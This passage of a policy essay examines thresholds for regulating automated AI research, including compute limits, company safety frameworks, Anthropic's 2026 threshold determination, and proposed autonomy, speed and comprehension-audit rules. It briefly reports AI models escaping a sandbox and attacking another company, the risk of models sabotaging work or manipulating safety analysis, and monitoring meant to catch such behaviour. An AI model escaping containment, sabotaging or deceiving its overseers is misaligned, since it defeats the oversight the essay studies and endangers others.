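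Erben and colleagues wrote that thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept improving existing models with little extra compute instead of training larger ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025. GPT-5 is partial evidence of it, though Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. The EU's treatment of modified models gives companies more room to take this approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

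Inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, is a larger omission. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Most of an AI research agent's work, such as reading results, writing code and deciding what to run next, is inference. A company that goes from ten copies of an agent to ten thousand greatly increases its capacity for research without changing the model's training compute.

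### How fast a fixed line erodes

Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and that better algorithms and data divide that requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years, the compute needed is:

10^26 / *g*^*t*

If *g* is 3, the requirement falls to about 10^25 after two years and 4 × 10^23 after five. A capability that first appeared at California's threshold would therefore need computing power close to the EU's threshold after about two years. If *g* is 9, the requirement falls to about 10^24 after two years. Both values are illustrative, but *g* would rise from 3 to 9 if AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, because each year would bring two threefold improvements instead of one. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace was about overall model improvement, so it doesn't establish that the pace of efficiency gains has doubled.

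The best current estimate of *g* is about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave it in February 2026 after trying to account for all stages of training.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Basis | FLOP needed after two years | After five years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | Illustrative | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
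| 9 | Illustrative | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^21 | About 1 year |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1 year |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 4 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^17 | 7 months |

With an annual gain of 50, the five-year figure is about five minutes' work for one of the chips Meta used, which is implausible and a good reason not to extend any of these rates very far. Even the one-year rates rest on weak evidence, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks don't last long enough to track a trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3 by comparing the prices of running open models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead looked for the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. One reply to that analysis argued that 60 was too high, partly because developers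 increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3 was too low.

The formula also assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this, finding that most of the gains it examined between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, its advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A small developer would then benefit less than the frontier figures suggest, and the threshold would erode more slowly. Distillation and better data speed up the erosion, since a small developer can use both.

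Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while growth in frontier training compute pushes more models above it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to examine the newest capabilities should raise it as the frontier advances, which Erben and colleagues estimate would mean roughly doubling it every six months. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill has to lower it, but this also brings in old models that have never caused trouble. *The Closing Window* (2026) shares this second aim and points out that a training limit works only while models below it remain safe.

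For automated research, raising the compute threshold makes more sense at first, because the companies with the most compute are also the furthest along. A higher threshold will stop being enough once a model trained with little compute can do the same research.

### What could replace or repair it

Adding up all the compute a company spends on AI research would count the thousand small experiments. It would also measure experiment compute, one of the two main inputs in the models of accelerating AI progress that Cotra and Tadepalli use. Regulators could estimate the total from the number of chips, the hours they run and their average use, without asking about secret training methods. But companies use the same chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Erben and colleagues note that utilisation records can't separate processes sharing a chip. The total also doesn't show which model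 deserves attention.

Counting all inference would be a mistake because it would mostly measure popularity. A company with a widely used chatbot would rank above a secretive laboratory running thousands of research agents. Counting only inference used for AI research would measure the right thing, but the company would have to label each use, which is difficult when the same agent might improve both customer product code and training code. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed technical defence of compute thresholds treats enforcement on inference as an open problem.

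Company size is simpler to check than training compute, because audited accounts are harder to dispute than estimates of FLOP. California's SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor measure of research. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would have only the lighter duties, however advanced its models were.

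A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A hypothetical threshold of $500 million a year would have just missed Anthropic in 2023, but the company now spends at an annual rate about 80 times that threshold. A spending rule also holds up better as training becomes more efficient, because companies have tended to put the savings into larger models instead of cutting their budgets. However, it could miss a small company that starts from a strong open model and needs little money to make it dangerous. If *g* is near 10, there could be many such companies within a few years.

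Compute could also remain as a first filter, with testing to decide what happens next. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes this for the United States. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks, one of which is automated research that could accelerate the other three. Compute works well as a first filter, but models below the threshold would not be tested. The EU can partly address this gap by designating models below its own threshold, provided that the Commission learns of them.

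The most workable trigger for regulation is probably a combination of measures. Regulators would use research spending or total research compute to identify the companies to watch, use training compute to cover large models from anyone else, and keep the power to add a model that neither measure covered. The tests of a model's research ability would still need a standard for how much is too much.

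## What thresholds have the AI companies set for themselves?

Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks include standards for how much research ability is too much. Each trigger is a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do and not on what it cost to train. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which provides some evidence of how these thresholds work in practice.

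### What the policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times their cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

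Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Because gains in AI multiply from year to year, this squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity, which may not double progress.

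OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

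Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Another covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach these levels, which rules that apply only at release would not cover.

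Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research. xAI's August 2025 framework also had no such threshold, although it addressed loss of control by limiting how often a model may lie in a standard test.

| Threshold | Trigger | Test | Required safeguard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | No fixed test; Anthropic weighs trends, forecasts and evaluations | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing, risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
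| OpenAI, High | Like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Evaluations on research and engineering tasks | Security controls at OpenAI's "High" standard | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research | Superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
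| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Early-warning evaluations | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety case | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI | Early-warning evaluations | Stronger protection still, and a safety case | As above |

The thresholds are further apart than their similar wording suggests. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling its rate of progress, but OpenAI's requires a fivefold acceleration. That pace must also last several months, which makes it a very late sign. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop. A superhuman research agent might appear earlier, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues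 that OpenAI hasn't explained how such an agent would differ from today's models, which already beat people at some narrow research tasks.

### How the thresholds have changed since 2023

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level justified stronger safeguards. In the same revision it added its first threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

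The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* split its AI R&D threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would cross the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it led to two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018–2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year in "effective" training compute, which combines raw compute with gains in efficiency. Two years at that pace is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

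Within a year, the lower threshold had become hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy. The new one has no threshold for entry-level research, although a separate entry on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings covers some of the same danger.

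The February rewrite also changed what happens at a threshold. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

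Anthropic has also changed the burden of proof. From October 2024, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the present policy, the automated-research threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt, which used to favour more safeguards, can now leave the threshold formally unmet.

In April 2026, Anthropic removed the phrase about 2018–2024 progress from its threshold. It explained that readers could have taken the phrase to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, and that it had meant the pace. In July, it also excluded cases where progress stays constant or slows but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This exclusion makes sense for the danger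 of capabilities arriving too soon, but it doesn't address the danger of people losing oversight, which can grow while progress stays at the same pace.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated automated research as part of "model autonomy". The revised framework gave self-improvement its own category, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk. Without those lower grades, the framework has no official step before High at which outsiders would learn that a model was getting close to it.

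DeepMind's wording became less exact. Its May 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up, whereas the 2025 version refers only to "substantially" faster progress. The threefold figure was of little use because nobody can measure that pace well, but removing it leaves even more to the company's judgement.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

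Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the survey, but its more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

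Anthropic's August report, which described its models as of July 15, addressed acceleration and kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found Anthropic noticeably less confident than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought that AI had been key to sustaining the faster trend.

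METR objected to the phrase "less than two" in the public report. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, since one private indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That seems right, because the threshold was two and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true factor was above or below it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

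As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it told investors that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports three days later. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

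On November 10 Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of improvement, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

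Acting on a forecast has an advantage over waiting for benchmark scores, which measure existing models and so show that research has sped up only after that research is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic had them removed from METR's public assessment.

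### What the policy required in November

Very little in the policy forced Anthropic to change course. It planned five things for this threshold, and some of them were well advanced:

- Anthropic would complete "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April.
- It would reach an "eyes on everything" state, recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.
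- It would assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and have people try to fool its auditing methods.
- Its own staff and tools would become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early, in a comparison that covered its biological weapons filters.
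- It would report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even governments could not steal its models and use them for catastrophic harm, and that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse them. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence because AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis and could manipulate it. However, Anthropic has not promised to meet these conditions unless its rivals do.

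One clause could still force Anthropic to delay development and deployment. It applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Clear evidence about competitors is hard to get, and Anthropic could hardly be sure that it was alone, because OpenAI had announced an intern-level research assistant two months earlier.

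The November determination also exposed a drafting flaw. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model had. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a review yet. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports anyway, but the requirement would be more dependable if it applied once the company met the threshold by either route.

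Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of its determination that it had met the threshold. At the end of November it introduced a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, although its policy did not require one. On December 2 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current, so it had not yet changed the rules that follow from meeting the threshold.

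### Why METR's "about twice" is a different test

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast came out five days before Anthropic's determination, and it is tempting to treat one as proof of the other. They use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with progress that had no significant help from AI:

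current rate ≥ 2 × the higher of (expected rate without AI, fastest sustained rate without AI)

Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some index during METR's baseline period and now gain 20. METR would report a doubling. If the fastest sustained progress without AI was 12 points a year, Anthropic's threshold would be 24 and the company would be below it. If AI had already been helping during the baseline period, and both the baseline rate and the fastest sustained rate would have been 8 without it, the threshold would be 16 and the company would be above it. Under the old wording, if the 2018–2024 average was 6 points, the threshold would be 12.

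If the 2025 speed-up came from something other than AI, as Anthropic believed, and lasted long enough to count as sustained progress, it raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach.

METR's finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, while the policy is about AI capabilities in aggregate. A model could start improving twice as fast at problems with a checkable answer while its judgement about what to research kept improving at the old rate.

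The policy's requirement about cause is easier to meet than METR's headline might suggest, because Anthropic needs only to find it *plausible* that automation accounts for a *substantial* part of the doubling. METR guessed 80 percent. Tadepalli's estimate was less than half, and even that could count as substantial. METR's report is good evidence that the threshold was near, but someone could accept every number in it and still reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold, or had met it months earlier.

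### Should companies set their own thresholds?

AI companies have information that nobody else has. A regulator who based a threshold on published benchmarks would lack most of what METR found informative at Anthropic.

Companies can also fix a bad rule quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. That spring, the European Commission had not committed to updating a compute threshold that officials and companies already considered outdated.

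Voluntary policies can also produce real work and disclosure, as with the goal on finding flaws in safeguards. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

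However, a company that can revise its thresholds quickly can also move one as it gets close to it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that it had been met, and it narrowed the acceleration threshold one week before the date that its August report assessed. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for the July change and still declared the threshold met four months later, which a company determined to avoid it would not have done. Dropping the entry-level threshold is harder to defend, because it was the one that would have applied while people could still check most of the work.

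Vague terms cause trouble even when a company acts in good faith. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), that if this was not Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that reaching the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. OpenAI was more cautious with a newer model, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Treating a threshold as crossed when the company can't show otherwise is a better rule for automated research too, because the estimates are so wide.

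Nobody outside the companies enforces these thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic insider concedes that people easily came to see the policy as a binding promise, although the company could always revise it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment at the automated-research threshold is to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the revised policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

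Outside testing of this risk has also lagged at OpenAI. The critic of its red line notes that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none evaluated it for self-improvement. The companies' legal compliance documents don't fill the gap. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in documents separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. Tellingly, Anthropic disclosed its determination in a prospectus, where the law already punishes misleading statements.

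The remaining objection is that some of these commitments depend on what rivals do. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's strictest commitments depend on its competitors' actions. Both positions are understandable, since stopping alone might achieve little. But together they make the strongest safeguards least secure when competition is most intense, which is also when companies have the most reason to automate their research.

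The companies' knowledge is a good reason to have them propose thresholds and supply the data, but it doesn't justify letting them decide alone whether they have crossed one. An outside body could make that decision and approve any change to the wording, while the company could still adopt a stricter threshold immediately. The thresholds should also start earlier. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards.

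## Could a threshold be set on autonomy, speed or human understanding?

A regulator could base earlier thresholds on the research itself rather than on what a model can do. It could consider how much of the research AI leads, how fast the research is improving the company's models, and whether the staff still understand what they are building. These measures relate more directly to the dangers of automated research than training compute does, but the companies hold most of the evidence for them.

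### Why many researchers doubt fixed lines

Outside verification matters a great deal to the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed for the OECD and Oxford in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56. Support for each type of threshold was as follows:

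| Type of threshold | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, taking safeguards into account | 1.13 |
| Risk (probability and severity of harm) | 1.07 |
| Red lines (capabilities unacceptable whatever the safeguards) | 1.01 |
| Other types | 0.94 |
| Training compute | 0.28 |

The experts rated each type separately, so the small gaps between the first four mean little. The low score for compute is more informative. In a public consultation held alongside the survey, 11 of 45 participants raised the autonomy of AI systems as a possible basis for thresholds. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

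In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether any "red lines" should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025: seven current and four former employees of frontier companies, nine academics, three other people from industry and two from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and also covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such models or keep them in-house, and how serious the risks were.

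Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, instead count 14 in the study's chart of responses who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both counts are majorities, but the group was small and its members had agreed to spend an hour on the subject.

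The same researchers were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One problem was how to specify the line. A forecaster told the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with runaway progress, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry well but is very hard to measure. Others thought enforcement would need intolerable surveillance, or that a line would block useful work if drawn early and be useless if drawn late. A researcher at a frontier company expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Recent history gives this some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, so a 2024 rule that halted development once AI wrote 50 percent would have stopped all three, whether or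 not the code was dangerous.

Five participants clearly preferred disclosure to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Field and colleagues also write that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures. These findings are compatible because someone can want companies to report more and also want a limit.

Disclosure alone doesn't establish when anyone should act. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of a published metric would indicate too much risk, and note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said at what point its automation figures would lead to limits. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, the argument over each figure would start only after it was released, when the company had the most to lose by stopping. A threshold that triggers an outside examination rather than an automatic halt meets much of the researchers' objection, because a badly chosen one would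 lead to an unnecessary inspection, not a stoppage.

### Autonomy

A draft rule could read: *if AI systems lead every task in a line of research for 30 days, an outside reviewer must examine the work before the developer uses its results in a training run.*

The company would submit a list of its research projects, a grade for each task on the 0-to-5 automation scale, and activity logs to support the grades. Project-level figures are necessary because a company-wide average doesn't show how AI-led tasks are spread across projects. If AI leads 26 percent of a company's work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or it might lead every task in about a quarter of the projects, which would then have no human lead.

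Perhaps few projects meet this condition yet. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on November 30, 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. That could change quickly. In July, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, wrote that the company was "pushing toward" a next step in which Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

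A company could avoid the rule by leaving one task to a person. If an employee picked one of three experiments an AI system had proposed, or approved a summary of the results, the project would no longer be AI-led throughout. The company could also have staff write slightly longer instructions and then classify the work as collaboration.

To prevent this, the rule could name the tasks that matter most, such as choosing experiments and accepting results, and apply when AI leads any of them. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Choosing experiments is therefore likely to be among the last tasks people hand over. The reviewer could also check whether human approval ever changes anything. If an employee has accepted 400 proposals in a row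 after spending a few seconds on each, AI is leading the work, however the company has graded it.

The draft rule would also cover too many people, because hobbyists can run automated research loops on a single chip using open-source software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The rule should apply only to companies that regulators have already identified by their research spending or total compute.

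*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson, 2026), the first part of a series from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, also examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The institute's project page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

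### Speed

Autonomy matters less if the concern is that dangerous capabilities will arrive before anyone is prepared. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that automation could compress years of advances into months or less. A regulator with this concern would want to measure the speed of AI progress directly.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a three-step procedure: quantify AI progress, establish the past trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. A rule based on this procedure might require a developer to notify the regulator and undergo an outside risk assessment if its models improve at twice the baseline rate or faster over six months. The evidence would be scores on an agreed set of tests for every model the developer had trained, including unreleased ones.

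The baseline is hard to set because the tests change. When METR updated its measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The old figure was a doubling every seven months. A regulator comparing the two would find that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but wouldn't know how much of the change came from the models and how much from the new tasks. Whenever the tests change, the regulator has to recalculate the baseline with the new ones.

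A baseline that moves with recent progress causes a different problem. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year and then speed up to 20. That doubling meets the threshold. But if 20 becomes the next baseline, the models' gains can rise to 39 points a year without meeting it again. A permanently fixed baseline, or a limit stated in points per year, would be better.

Any rule that requires sustained progress involves a delay. If a company is moving at *k* times the old pace and the rule takes *t* months to confirm it, the company will have made *k* × *t* months of progress at the old rate by the time anyone acts. METR dated the faster trend at Anthropic from October 2025 and published its estimate of 1.9 times the old pace in November 2026. In those 13 months, Anthropic would have made about 25 months of progress at the old rate. Shortening the test period reduces the delay but makes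 it easier to mistake one unusually good model for a trend.

It may be impossible to establish well how much of a speed-up AI caused. That requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI, which is getting harder to make. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes a notice in which METR explained that more developers were refusing to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still took part were probably the ones AI helped least, which would make the measured benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

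Whether a doubling threshold has been met also depends on whether it measures researcher productivity or model progress. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if Anthropic's eightfold rise in code came without a fall in quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output under every economic model tried. On that disputed estimate, a rule on researcher productivity could have applied by mid-2026, while it was still debatable months later whether a rule on model progress would apply. For a regulator worried about how long society has to prepare, model progress is the right quantity to measure, whatever its cause, because a dangerous capability that arrives two years early does the same harm whether AI assistance or extra chips sped it up.

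With results as spread out as METR's, a company that chose its own method of analysis could often report a number below two without falsifying anything. The regulator should choose the method in advance and decide how sure it must be of a doubling before the rule applies. On METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic would be well short of a rule that required proof of a doubling and just short of one that used the best estimate. It would have met a rule that applied whenever a doubling could not be ruled out. That last standard will produce false alarms, so it is suitable for triggering an assessment but not a halt.

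### Human understanding

A speed limit does not address the other danger, which is that staff lose track of their own work. Some employees already describe this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, were worse at finding bugs and were not significantly faster on average.

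Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. As a rule: *if the people responsible for a piece of research can't explain it to an independent auditor, the developer must stop building on it, and hold back any system that depends on it, until they can.* The audit would have six stages:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge join the company for an extended period and learn its systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
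2. They follow the research as it happens. They watch for large training runs and releases, and for warning signs such as a team producing more code while its reviewers comment less.
3. They choose a "contribution" to examine, sometimes at random and sometimes because of a warning sign. It might be a new dataset, a change to the training method or an experiment and its conclusions, even if hundreds of agents did the work.
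4. They study the code, logs and records of decisions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what it built, why, and how it can fail. Staff may use AI to find a file but not to produce an answer.
5. They award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.
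6. A review board compares results across the company, looks for inconsistent grading and revises the standards.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for its own decisions, and have a good grasp of the results. One person needn't know everything, as long as somebody in the room can answer each question. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows.

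In an invented example, a team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the tool ignores any test that stops early. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. The tool could have promoted a version whose test stopped early, and nobody knows whether it has. The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every change to the code. In another invented case, an engineer discards an odd result but understands what happened and admits being unable to justify the decision. That team passes. An audit can establish that people know what they did, but not that they did it well, so a pass shouldn't count as evidence that a system is safe.

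The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and auditors examine *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 25 percent of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. If only 5 percent would fail, reaching the same 99 percent takes 90 audits, but 17 audits would still find a failure 58 percent of the time. So even when a single failure is a good reason to stop a project, it is weak evidence that the whole company has lost understanding.

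The easiest way to cheat in an audit of understanding is to cram beforehand. A company could go further and employ skilled explainers to study AI-made work after the fact and answer the auditors' questions, even though nobody understood the work when the company approved it. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and a requirement that the understanding existed at the time of approval. The last is the most important, and auditors could enforce it using dated records of what the approver read, asked and changed before signing. Bodkin and colleagues would also bar companies from punishing staff for a failed audit, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. Auditors have an incentive to go easy on a company that pays them or can end their access, which is a reason for someone else to appoint them.

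No AI company has tried any of this. The available data come from Bodkin and colleagues' study of 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Throughout the period from early 2024 to June 2026, a second person reviewed around 80 percent of ordinary code changes with no detected AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, though it fell less among repositories that were active throughout. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for code with detectable AI use and 46 percent for other code.

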